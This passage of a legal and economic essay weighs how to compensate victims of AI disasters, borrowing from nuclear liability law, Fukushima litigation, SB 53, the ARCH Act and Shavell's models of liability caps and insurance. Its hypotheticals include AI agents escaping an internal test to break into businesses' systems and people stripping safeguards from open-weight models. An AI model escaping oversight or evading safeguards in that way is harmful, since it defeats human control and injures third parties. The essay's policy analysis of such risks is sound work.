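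If the scheme covers misuse, it also has to exclude crimes to which the model contributed little. SB 53's test of material contribution seems about right. The bill version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would be too strict for the pathogen case, because releasing a model may make an attack easier without making one probable.

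SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). If other foundation models counted as sources, any developer could argue that a criminal would have got the same help from a competitor's model.

### Tying the harm to a model

Claimants have to prove that a particular model contributed to the event and that the event caused their own loss. The first point is the same for all 3,000 wholesalers, so the scheme should investigate it once and apply the finding to everyone.

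An investigator would start with a wholesaler's server logs, which show when the intruder entered and which outside machines it used. The cloud company's records may show who rented those machines and whether they exchanged data with an AI provider. The investigator would then compare the developer's logs of prompts and outputs with the commands on the wholesaler's servers. The wholesaler holds only its own server logs. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no logs of the attack, and the investigator may have to recover the model's files from the attacker's computer.

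SB 53's incident reports would not fill this gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the report needs only a short description and is exempt from the state's public records law. A compensation scheme would have to make developers keep detailed logs for a fixed period and hand them to investigators after an event. Those logs contain users' private conversations, so access would need strict limits.

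Developers may not keep good evidence voluntarily. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. To counter this, the scheme could have officials presume that a developer's model was involved if other evidence points to the developer and it cannot produce the logs it had to keep. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving otherwise. Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model behaves much like a criminal, courts should let the case reach a jury without further proof of the developer's carelessness. That would help victims who fall outside the scheme.

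For the second link, the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries uses a published table. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. An AI scheme could likewise presume that the attack caused the loss of any trade a wholesaler lost while its systems were down.

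Presuming causation becomes expensive when the link between the incident and the loss is weak. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed to a settlement that presumed causation for many businesses near the Gulf coast and assessed other claims largely by whether the business's revenue had dipped and recovered. BP later complained that it was paying for losses unrelated to the oil, but the courts held it to the agreement. A presumption is reasonable for a business whose logs show the intrusion, but a restaurant 500 miles away should have to prove why its revenue fell.

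### Lost trade and other financial losses

The scheme's designers have to decide separately which losses count towards the trigger and which the scheme pays. The escaped agents cause $900 million of damage by one measure and $12.9 billion by another, before counting the restaurants' losses. A California Assembly committee recorded that an earlier version of SB 53 covered damage to "rights in money or property". The final law covers only property, including intangible property. In a compensation scheme, lost trade should count towards the trigger, because it makes up most of the cost of a cyberattack.

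SB 53 also excludes falls in the value of shares, and a compensation scheme should do the same. A company's shares fall partly because the company has lost money, so paying both the company and its shareholders would compensate the same loss twice.

It is harder to decide whether to pay the restaurants. Paying them would add $6 billion to the bill, at $2 million for each wholesaler's customers, and their own suppliers and staff could then make similar claims. Judges have struggled to find a workable limit on such claims, but a legislature can choose one. It could limit payment for lost trade to businesses whose systems the agents entered and businesses that lost a listed service, such as card payments, for more than three days. Japan went further after Fukushima and paid for much purely financial loss. Under the narrower rule, the restaurants would get nothing, but they would know that in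 advance and could look for insurance that covers the failure of a supplier.

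## Choosing who is liable

The families of the 130 patients in the dosing-error case could sue the model's developer, the company that sold the hospital software, or the hospitals that relied on it. Each defendant would have good reason to blame the other two, and the families would pay lawyers and experts until a court decided who was liable.

According to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, almost every country's nuclear liability law channels claims to the plant's operator, even if suppliers, transporters or consultants contributed to the accident. This avoids argument over which of them is liable.

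### Why nuclear law chose a single defendant

A reactor maker earns a fixed price from a sale, but under ordinary product liability law it might owe billions if the reactor failed decades later. American manufacturers were unwilling to sell on those terms. According to *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008), the international conventions adopted channelling mainly to protect American suppliers. A 1959 study by Harvard Law School and an industry association had concluded that the easiest way to protect suppliers was to abolish victims' claims against them.

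India's 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from the suppliers of defective equipment. The energy lawyer Heffron found that uncertainty about suppliers' liability had deterred foreign investors. India's parliament removed this right of recovery in December 2025.

Insurers worried about having to split their cover for one accident among many policies. Suppose they can put up $1 billion in total for one nuclear accident. If the operator and 19 suppliers all need policies against the same accident, insurers have to divide the money, perhaps into $50 million a policy. If victims can prove fault only against the valve maker, they have $50 million to share. If only the operator can be liable, insurers can offer the whole $1 billion in a single policy.

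This concentration of insurance is one of two main reasons for channelling given in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on a nuclear liability treaty among mostly western European countries. The other is to avoid "complicated and lengthy actions and counter-actions" over who is liable. A public authority designates the operator, usually the licence holder, and courts must accept that designation, so victims know whom to claim from.

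The Paris Convention also bars most recourse. If operators could recover their payments from suppliers, each supplier would need its own insurance, and the extra premiums would not increase victims' compensation. The exceptions, which are much like those in Japan's Act, are intentional damage and recourse agreed by contract.

### Legal and economic channelling

Japan and the Paris Convention use legal channelling, under which victims can sue only the operator. The United States uses economic channelling, under which victims can also sue a reactor maker, but the operator's insurance pays for anyone found liable. Faure and Vanden Borre note that after the Three Mile Island accident, one law firm represented the operator, the plant's designer and its builder. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability*, legal channelling grew out of economic channelling and gave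 suppliers more protection.

Faure and Vanden Borre prefer the American form. They object that legal channelling gives only the operator a financial reason to take care, because no one else is liable, and they doubt that the savings in legal costs justify this. They also argue that American suppliers remain fully exposed to liability. That seems overstated, because they explain elsewhere that the operator's insurance policy covers the suppliers. A supplier in an American lawsuit has to hand over documents and defend its reputation, but the operator's insurer pays the damages.

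### The natural-disaster exemption

Channelling helps victims only if the law holds the operator liable. The exemption for exceptional natural disasters in Japan's 1961 Act could have released TEPCO from liability, because the 2011 earthquake was the largest ever recorded in Japan. TEPCO would then have owed victims nothing under the Act, and the government would have had only a general duty to help them.

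Miyazaki (2021), in *Nuclear Compensation*, describes a brief debate about the exemption, after which the government decided, for various political reasons, not to apply it. The government's legal case relied on a comparison with an earlier tsunami of similar height. Vásquez-Maignan lists heights of 38.2 metres in 1896 and 38.0 metres in 2011 on the same coast.

The decision was good for victims, but because the wording was loose, ministers had to decide during an emergency whether the evacuees could claim from anyone. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, has no exemption for natural disasters. It exempts operators only when the accident is directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and whether anyone else is liable then depends on ordinary law.

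Even a war exemption would be risky in an AI law, because governments carry out cyberattacks in peacetime and a developer would have an incentive to call one an act of war. Insurers made this argument when they refused to pay the drug company Merck after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which American officials blamed on Russia's military. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act contains no exemption for war or natural disasters.

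### The suits against the reactor makers

General Electric (GE), Toshiba and Hitachi supplied the Fukushima reactors. In 2014 a group that grew to about 3,800 people sued all three in Tokyo for a symbolic ¥100 each, arguing that the channelling rule was unconstitutional. The district court dismissed the case in 2016, and appeals failed.

American sailors who had joined the relief effort also sued GE in California. In 2020 a federal appeals court decided that GE was protected, but only because it chose to apply Japanese law. An AI scheme with victims in dozens of countries could not rely on foreign courts to make the same choice. If California shielded a hospital software company from claims, French patients might still sue it in France. Countries with nuclear power deal with this problem through treaties, but there are no such treaties for AI.

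The protection also had a drawback, because no court had to decide whether the immune makers shared the blame for the plant's design. The emergency power equipment stood on the ground floor and in the basements of the main buildings, where the tsunami flooded it. Channelling did not stop shareholders from suing TEPCO's former executives, though a high court overturned a 2022 ruling against the executives, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*.

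### The suits against the state

Victims got further with claims against the government under a separate law, the State Redress Act, which makes the state liable for officials' unlawful acts and failures to act. They argued that the industry ministry should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against a large tsunami.

Venis (2021) reported in *Courts order Japanese government to pay damages for historic nuclear disaster* that, by April 2021, 14 lower-court rulings had split evenly on whether the Japanese state was liable for the Fukushima disaster. In September 2020, the Sendai High Court ordered the state and TEPCO to pay about $9.5 million to 3,550 plaintiffs. Two panels of the Tokyo High Court then reached opposite conclusions on the state's liability within two months of each other.

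The government argued in these cases that it could not have predicted the tsunami or prevented the accident. Yet it had not considered the same tsunami exceptional enough to exempt TEPCO from liability. The two positions are legally compatible because the exemption and the state's duty to regulate involve different tests, but victims might understandably find them hard to reconcile.

In June 2022 the judges ruled for the state by three votes to one in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022). The facts were largely agreed:

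- In 2002 a government committee estimated a roughly 20% chance, within 30 years, of a major tsunami earthquake somewhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima.
- In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres against the plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.
- TEPCO took no immediate protective measures and asked a civil engineering society to study the question further.

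The majority asked whether an order from the ministry would have prevented the accident. Before 2011 the usual defence was a seawall, so the judges assumed TEPCO would have built one to stop the predicted wave. That wave would have come over the south-east side of the site and flooded it about 2.6 metres deep. The real wave came from the east as well and was up to 5.5 metres deep around the buildings. The majority concluded that the wall would probably have failed, so the ministry's inaction had not caused the disaster.

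Justice Miura, who dissented, thought the majority had asked too little of the ministry. The law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, and the predicted wave was five times as high as the one the plant was designed for. A seawall would take years to build, but in the meantime TEPCO could have made the rooms with the emergency power equipment watertight, and the buildings' structure withstood the tsunami. If the ministry had acted by mid-2003, TEPCO would have had more than seven years to do the work. Few experts had discussed watertight rooms before 2011, but Miura thought this was partly because nobody had published the 2008 estimate. He would have made the state and TEPCO each liable for all of the damage.

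Miura seems to have the better argument about what a careful regulator would have done. The majority judged the ministry by the industry's usual practice, which the ministry was supposed to improve. It is harder to judge whether watertight rooms would have saved the reactors. Justice Kusano, who sided with the majority, concluded that if the tsunami had been only as large as predicted, the reactors would probably have avoided a meltdown even without new defences. But he was "filled with horror" at how much of this depended on luck.

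The ruling left TEPCO solely responsible for paying just over ¥1.4 billion to some 3,700 people, or about ¥380,000 each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The source of the money changed little, because the state was already financing TEPCO's payments. Justice Kanno, also in the majority, wrote that the state should bear the greatest share of responsibility for helping victims of a nuclear disaster, regardless of negligence. He saw that as a matter for the compensation system, separate from the state's liability for wrongdoing.

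If a government gains the power to block dangerous AI models, victims will surely sue it when it fails to use that power. Under the Japanese majority's reasoning, they would have to show that the industry's usual precautions at the time would have prevented the disaster. If no lab knew how to control its agents reliably, the victims would lose. If a compensation scheme needs public money, the government should commit to providing it in advance, without requiring victims to prove that officials were negligent.

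### Who could prevent an AI disaster?

Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant liable and protects the company that designed the reactor, whereas the main AI proposals make the developer liable and protect the deployer. The two approaches overlap when customers reach a model over the internet, because the developer then usually runs the model as well as having designed it, combining the roles of reactor designer (GE) and plant operator (TEPCO). But the nuclear precedent does not settle who should be liable for AI, and each party's ability to prevent harm has to be considered separately.

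| Party | What it could do to prevent harm | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test and train the model, monitor its use, withdraw it | See how each customer relies on the output |
| Company that fine-tunes (trains an existing model further) | Test the changed model, keep its safeguards | Find every flaw left by the original training |
| Deployer | Limit what the model can control, have staff check its output | Inspect or retrain the model |
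| Cloud provider | Check who rents its machines, shut them down in an attack | Know what most customers' programs are doing |
| User | Follow instructions, report faults | Pay for a disaster |
| Publisher of open weights | Test the model before publication, including with its safeguards removed | Monitor, repair or recall copies |

Economists who study liability generally want to place it on the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Trout cites several analyses that find this is usually the developer. Deployers can prevent less harm as models become more autonomous, or as developers come to know much more about the models than their customers do.

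That is clearly right for agents that escape from an internal test, because no deployer or user is involved. In the pathogen case, it depends on which model was used. If a criminal got help from a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could have trained the model to refuse, or noticed the requests. If another company had removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, that company could have prevented the harm by leaving them in place. In the dosing case, the software company may have had the cheapest precaution, which was to check each dose against a safe maximum.

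### Three ways to allocate liability

Trout's proposal to make developers exclusively liable is the closest to nuclear law. It would reduce litigation and let insurers commit as much money as possible to one set of policies. Families in the dosing case would know whom to sue, and hospitals would not need insurance against a disaster that began with someone else's model.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act also makes developers liable, but it doesn't make them the only defendants. The bill's strict liability applies to "frontier AI developers", companies that have trained a model using more than a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations and that develop or control a model capable of catastrophic harm. A parent company that manages the developer's training or release decisions is also liable, but a passive investor is not. If one such developer builds on another's model, victims can claim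 the full amount from either. The developer that pays can then recover a share from the other, based on how much each contributed to the harm.

The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, users, toolmakers and universities only from liability under the bill itself, so the families could still sue the hospitals for negligence. This lets victims claim from more parties and preserves the hospitals' reason to be careful, but it loses much of the insurance advantage of channelling, because hospitals would still need cover for the same disaster.

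The bill also leaves a gap for fine-tuning. A small company that strips the safeguards from someone else's model is exempt from strict liability because it has not trained its own model above the computing threshold, so the original developer pays. Victims could sue the small company for negligence, but it may not have the money to pay damages. The bill gives the original developer a right to recover a share only from other developers, and does not settle whether ordinary state law would let it recover from anyone else.

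The remaining option is to make everyone who contributed liable and let them recover from one another. Some of the federal drafts come close to this by placing duties on both developers and deployers. If each party is liable for the whole damage, victims can claim from whichever has money, and the others pay their shares later. But if the developer goes bankrupt, a hospital that bore 2% of the blame could owe 100% of the damages. If each party is liable only for its own share, the hospital owes only 2%, but the victims lose the developer's 98%.

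| | Trout's proposal | ARCH Act | Shared liability with recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the dosing victims can sue | Developer | Developer, plus others under existing law | Everyone who contributed |
| Who needs insurance for the disaster | Developer | Developer, and others for their own negligence | Everyone |
| Deployer's reason to take care | Only its contract with the developer | Negligence claims | Recourse and direct claims |
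| Main weakness | Deployers may become careless | Small companies that strip safeguards | Many defendants, thinly spread insurance |

### Would deployers stop taking care?

Faure and Vanden Borre's objection to nuclear channelling also applies to deployers. Suppose the dosing error has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $1.3 billion, or $10 million per death. The software company could install the dose check for $2 million a year, which would cut the chance to 0.2% and prevent an average of $23.4 million of harm a year. The developer would have to spend $40 million a year on extra training and testing to achieve the same reduction.

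If only the developer is liable and has no recourse, the software company saves nothing by installing the check, so it won't install it. The developer won't spend $40 million to save $23.4 million either. The cheapest precaution goes unused, even though a solvent company is liable for all the harm.

Recourse may not work against a small company. If the software company is worth only $50 million, it can't pay damages above that amount, so it still won't spend $2 million on a safety check that saves it at most $900,000 a year. Full recourse might also bankrupt the company after an accident while covering little of the damage.

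A contract works better in this example. The developer can refuse to supply the model unless the software company installs the check, or pay for the check itself and still be more than $21 million a year better off. This works only if the developer knows that the model is calculating doses and can verify that the check is in place. That is realistic with a large supplier of hospital software, but much less so with thousands of small businesses that sign up online. Regulators would therefore still need to set safety rules for deployers in dangerous fields.

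Developers can also abuse contracts. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the case for the ARCH Act, includes the complaint that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model. The bill therefore cancels any agreement that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. Nuclear law allows recourse by contract, but the ban seems sensible for AI, where a few developers supply many small customers on standard terms. The ban should not stop a developer from requiring a dose check. Lawmakers should state this expressly, because a developer that sued over a missing check would be trying to recover much the same money that the ban prevents it from recovering.

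American nuclear law has another way to keep suppliers careful without letting victims sue them. Under a 2007 statute, suppliers share the cost of the American contribution to an international fund for accidents abroad, and the formula has to reflect the risk that each supplier's goods and services add. Large AI deployers could pay into a similar risk-based scheme, so a company whose hospital software checks doses would pay less than one whose software doesn't.

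The Paris Convention also lets a company that transports nuclear material take over the operator's liability, if both agree, the authorities approve and the transporter has the required financial security. A similar rule would suit a large company that fine-tunes a model so heavily that the original developer can no longer predict the model's behaviour. It is essential that this rule also require financial security, since otherwise developers could pass their liability to companies with no money.

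For models that developers run themselves, it is probably best to channel victims' claims for covered events to the developer and let it impose safety conditions on deployers. The developer should also be able to recover up to a fixed amount from companies that deliberately remove safeguards or break those conditions. A hospital software company could insure against a $20 million bill, but exposing it to a $1.3 billion bill would bring back the problem of many companies insuring against the same disaster.

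### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see who runs the copies, correct a flaw in them or withdraw the model. It is then more like GE, which designed reactors at Fukushima, than TEPCO, which operated them. By analogy with nuclear law, whoever runs the copy would be liable. Under the Paris Convention, when nuclear material has passed through several plants and then causes damage at one of them, only that plant's operator is liable. A similar rule might work for a bank that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, but it would be useless against a criminal with a few rented machines.

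The ARCH Act makes the publisher of a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or of a model derived from them, within five years of release. If a developer published a model in 2027 and a criminal used an altered copy to spread a pathogen in 2030, the developer would have to pay. It could hardly claim the alteration was unforeseeable, since people routinely strip safeguards from open-weight models.

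The strongest reason for this rule is that publication is the last point where a company with money can prevent the harm. A publisher that expects to pay will test what the model can do without its safeguards, and may keep the most dangerous models private. Without the rule, developers could escape liability for a dangerous model by giving it away.

If publishers were liable for harm caused by copies of their models, they would be paying for copies they cannot control and insurers cannot monitor. Some developers would stop publishing their strongest models. Outside researchers would then have fewer models to inspect, and small companies would depend more on a handful of suppliers. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are. Such liability seems reasonable for a model that can give expert help with a pathogen, and hard to justify for one whose abilities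 are already widely available.

The choice of exactly five years is also hard to justify. A shorter period might make sense because a model that gives criminals unusual help in 2027 may be far behind its rivals by 2029. But computing also gets cheaper, so more people can run the model in 2033 than at its release, which is a reason for a longer period. Liability might not even end after five years, because the bill separately makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and does not explain how the two rules fit together.

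An AI liability scheme should treat stolen model weights differently from published ones. If someone steals nuclear material, the Paris Convention generally leaves liability with the operator of the plant it came from. An AI scheme should likewise keep a developer liable for harm done with stolen weights, because only the developer could have guarded them.

Foreign publishers are harder to hold liable. When nuclear material arrives from a country outside the Paris Convention, the operator that agreed to receive it is liable during the journey, so victims can claim against someone in a treaty country. An AI law could similarly hold a cloud company liable if it sells access to a foreign open-weight model whose publisher has no assets in the country. The company could then decide whether the model was worth the risk and the cost of insurance. If a criminal downloads the weights directly from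 abroad, no such company is involved, and the victims would have to rely on public money.

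## Setting the standard of liability and the cap

A law that makes developers liable for covered events must also settle whether victims have to prove fault and how much one developer can owe. Both decisions affect what victims receive and how much a developer has reason to spend on safety.

### A model of safety spending

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for. With a liability cap added to his model, a developer chooses its safety spending to make this sum as small as possible:

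x + p(x) × min(H, A, K)

- x is the developer's yearly spending on safety.
- p(x) is the chance of a disaster in a year. It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.
- H is the harm a disaster would do.
- A is the developer's reachable assets, meaning what victims could actually collect through the courts.
- K is the liability cap. If the law sets no cap, K is infinite.
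- min(H, A, K) is the smallest of those three amounts, and so the most the developer can lose.

Society bears the whole harm, so its costs are x + p(x) × H. It gains from more safety spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. This happens when −p′(x) × H = 1, where −p′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the chance of disaster. The developer stops when −p′(x) × min(H, A, K) = 1. If its assets or the cap are smaller than the harm, each reduction in risk is worth less to the developer than to society, so it spends too little. Shavell proved that under strict liability a company with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

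How much the developer underspends on safety depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. If doubling the spending always halves the chance of disaster, the developer's best level of spending rises with the square root of what it can lose. A developer that can lose only an amount equal to a fifth of the harm would then spend about 45% of the right amount.

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no choices. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the developer has $20 billion of reachable assets, and there is no cap on its liability. A measure that costs $300 million a year would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average, for a net gain to society of $200 million. But the developer would decline it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $100 million a year, from $200 million to $100 million.

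A $15 billion cap makes this worse, because the measure then saves the developer only $75 million. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer stood to lose at least $60 billion, which is its $300 million cost divided by half a per cent.

Insurance can close the gap if the premium fully reflects the risk. Cover for the whole $100 billion would cost $1 billion a year without the measure and $500 million with it, before the insurer's own costs. The developer would buy the measure to save $500 million a year in premiums. But it wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

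The result depends on whether the insurer can see what the developer does. If the insurer charges $1 billion whether or not the developer takes the measure, the measure saves the developer nothing, which is less than it would save without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they can't. He also warns that such requirements may keep out companies with few assets. A rule that developers must own $100 billion would exclude far more developers than a rule that they must pay a $500 million premium.

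The model also assumes that the developer knows the risk. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate it. If the developer in the model believed that the measure would cut the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would expect to save only $50 million a year, even if it could pay for the whole disaster. An insurer would instead base the premium on its own estimate, and the developer would have to pay that premium every year, whatever it believed about the risk.

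### Fault or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing even if a disaster happens. This rewards care more than strict liability does, because under strict liability care only makes the developer less likely to owe damages.

Suppose that, under a negligence rule, courts would treat the $300 million measure as proper care. A developer that bought it would not be liable, while one that didn't could expect to lose 1% of its assets a year on average. The developer would therefore buy the measure if it had more than $30 billion, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. A developer with $40 billion would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability, and the developer with $20 billion would not buy it under either rule.

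Shavell proved this advantage of negligence more generally, but he assumed that care does not reduce the money available to victims. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Safety measures do cost money, but this cost makes little difference in this example. The developer can't lose in a disaster what it has already spent on safety, which lowers the strict liability threshold only from $60 billion to $59.7 billion.

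The larger weakness of negligence is that courts cannot always tell whether a developer took the required measure. If victims could prove that it was missing only half the time, the developer would expect to lose half a per cent of its assets a year. The threshold would rise from $30 billion to $60 billion, and negligence would lose its advantage over strict liability.

A court can check whether a developer tested a model's hacking ability before release, or whether anyone was monitoring its agents at the weekend, but it can hardly judge whether researchers tried hard enough to understand some odd behaviour, or whether a different training method would have been safer. To apply Judge Hand's test to an AI safety measure, a court would also have to know how much the measure reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Kierans and colleagues suggest that courts could use voluntary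 standards, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. These would help courts assess documented procedures, but would help much less with research. Strict liability leaves the developer to estimate how much a measure reduces the risk, and the developer usually knows the most about its own model.

The two rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose a model would earn $600 million a year before safety costs and damages. The safety measure would cost $300 million a year, and the model would still do $500 million of harm a year on average, so its total cost to society would be $800 million. If nobody else benefits, the developer should not release it.

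| Rule | Yearly cost the developer expects | Releases the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the measure | $300 million | Yes |
| Negligence, without the measure | $200 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $20 billion of assets | $200 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, insurance for all the harm | $800 million | No |

Now suppose the model also produces $900 million a year of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as medical discoveries that other companies copy. Society would gain $700 million a year from its release, but the fully insured developer would still hold it back. A government could solve this by paying for the discoveries. It could also make the risk cheaper for the developer, which is one argument for a cap.

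Strict liability is the better choice for a compensation scheme. In the example, half the risk remains after the developer has bought the measure, and under negligence the victims of that remaining risk would receive nothing. Negligence also loses its advantage for companies with limited assets if they must insure against the full harm at premiums that reflect their risk. Regulators can still require particular safety measures, but as Shavell points out, a company that merely obeys safety rules does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may take on too much risky activity.

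### Is a liability cap worth having?

The example partly supports Trout's case for a high cap backed by compulsory insurance. The measure saves the developer $100 million if liability is unlimited and uninsured, and $250 million if liability is capped at $50 billion and fully insured.

But the improvement comes from the insurance. If the law required the same $50 billion of insurance and set no cap, the developer would pay a premium to cover the first $50 billion of losses and would risk its own $20 billion beyond that. The measure would save the developer $350 million, and the developer would buy it.

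| Arrangement | Loss the developer pays for | Yearly saving from the measure | Buys it for $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $15 billion cap, no insurance | $15 billion | $75 million | No |
| $50 billion cap, no insurance | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| $50 billion cap, all of it insured | $50 billion | $250 million | No |
| No cap, $50 billion of insurance | $70 billion | $350 million | Yes |
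| No cap, all the harm insured | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Trout's concern about prohibitive premiums would be justified if the law required unlimited insurance, but the law can limit the required insurance while leaving liability unlimited, as Japan did for nuclear plants. He also thinks a cap much greater than about $200 billion would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful, because there is only so much they can usefully spend on preventing rare disasters. This is plausible but untested, and if correct, it supports a cap far above the roughly $20 billion that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

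Critics of nuclear power have long called liability caps a subsidy. Whether a cap is one depends on the company's wealth. For a developer with $20 billion and no duty to insure, a $50 billion cap is no subsidy, because the developer could never have paid more than $20 billion. For a developer with $500 billion, the cap removes half the damages from a $100 billion disaster. That is worth $500 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1%, and $250 million if the developer has bought the safety measure. The more dangerous developer gets the larger subsidy, which makes a cap a poor way to reward companies for useful discoveries compared with a research grant or a prize.

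A cap also leaves victims or the state to bear any losses above it. Kierans and colleagues note that the American nuclear cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm an accident can do. With a $50 billion cap, victims of the $100 billion disaster would get half their losses unless the state paid the rest.

The law should require as much insurance as the market and the industry can realistically provide, and leave the developer's own assets at risk for losses above that amount. If legislators need a cap to get the law passed, they should set it well above the required insurance and withdraw it from developers that behave recklessly. Similarly, under international shipping law, a shipowner generally loses its cap if it caused the loss intentionally, or recklessly while knowing that such a loss would probably result.

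### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophic harm that the developer risked but could never have paid for.

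In our example, a disaster would leave $80 billion of damage that the developer can't pay for. At a 1% chance a year, the developer can ignore $800 million of expected annual harm. Suppose the same weakness in its model also causes four smaller accidents a year, each doing $10 million of damage. Punitive damages of $200 million per accident would make the developer pay the missing $800 million. If the $300 million measure halved both the number of small accidents and the chance of disaster, the developer would buy it, because it would save $400 million in punitive damages and $100 million in expected losses from a disaster.

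This method is attractive because nobody has to find an insurer with $80 billion, and the developer starts paying before a disaster happens. But it works only if small accidents fairly indicate the larger risk. That may be true of agents that escape and break into computers. It is less likely for engineered pathogens, where the first serious accident could be the catastrophe. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster from a near miss, and opposing experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

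American law puts several obstacles in the way:

- Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that requirement, which would take new legislation or a large change in case law.
- The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is twenty times.
- In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case.
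- Many states set their own limits on punitive damages.

Most continental European courts don't award punitive damages. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging developers a fixed amount after each near miss and paying the money into a compensation fund. That would also prevent a windfall for whichever victim sued first. The American constitution also bans excessive fines, so the charge would need a published formula that links it to the risk.

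### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

Japan's nuclear law gives some evidence of how unlimited liability works in practice. It made TEPCO liable without fault and without a cap. Yet nearly three years after TEPCO calculated a possible 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant still had no protection against a tsunami that rose above the 10-metre ground level of its main buildings.

A June 2025 judgment of the Tokyo High Court, published by the Courts of Japan, describes how TEPCO responded to an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. On 10 June 2008, engineers briefed the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division for more than an hour and a half. They told him that keeping the water out would require a wall about 10 metres above the ground, or about 3 metres if there were also an offshore breakwater. The 15.7-metre estimate surprised everyone from outside the engineers' group. The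 executive asked for more information, then suspended the planning to wait for the civil engineering society's review. In February 2009, a department head told a meeting that included TEPCO's chairman that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come, but nobody asked him why they thought so.

TEPCO had very different estimates of the danger. A 2004 study for the company put the chance of a 10-metre wave at one of the reactors slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. The government committee's 2002 forecast gave a chance of about 6% in 30 years, or 0.2% a year, for a major tsunami earthquake in any given section of the trench. A court later put TEPCO's losses from the accident at ¥13.3 trillion. The expected loss was only about ¥130 million a year on the 2004 estimate. On the 2002 forecast, it was about ¥27 billion a year, assuming that every such earthquake would have flooded the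 plant, which overstates the risk.

Those figures differ by a factor of 200. TEPCO's net assets before the accident were roughly ¥2.5 trillion, so its inability to pay reduced its expected loss only about fivefold. Its choice of forecast could therefore have mattered much more than the limit on its assets, and unlimited liability does not correct a forecast that is too low. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

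The judgment also suggests that regulation influenced the engineers who wanted defences more than liability did. They expected that an expert who would review the plant for the regulator would insist on using the 2002 forecast, and they wanted to finish the work in time to pass that review. The court found that none of them thought a large tsunami was imminent.

This case shows that unlimited strict liability doesn't guarantee adequate precautions. It can't show that liability had no effect, because nobody knows what TEPCO would have done with a cap. TEPCO may also have expected the government to rescue it. Japan Atomic Power responded differently under the same law. Taking partial account of the 2002 forecast, it built an embankment and fitted some flood doors and barriers at its Tokai No. 2 plant between late 2008 and September 2009, though the High Court found that the buildings were still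 not properly watertight.

It is also uncertain whether a more cautious TEPCO would have prevented the accident. In January 2024, another panel of the Tokyo High Court could not find that a government order to build tsunami defences would have prevented it, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that an Osaka court took a similar view in September 2026. The Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to some of the 221 evacuees who had sued, and rejected their claims against the state. Both courts considered the effect of government orders, so they did not decide what TEPCO could have achieved by acting voluntarily in 2008.

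### The suit against TEPCO's directors

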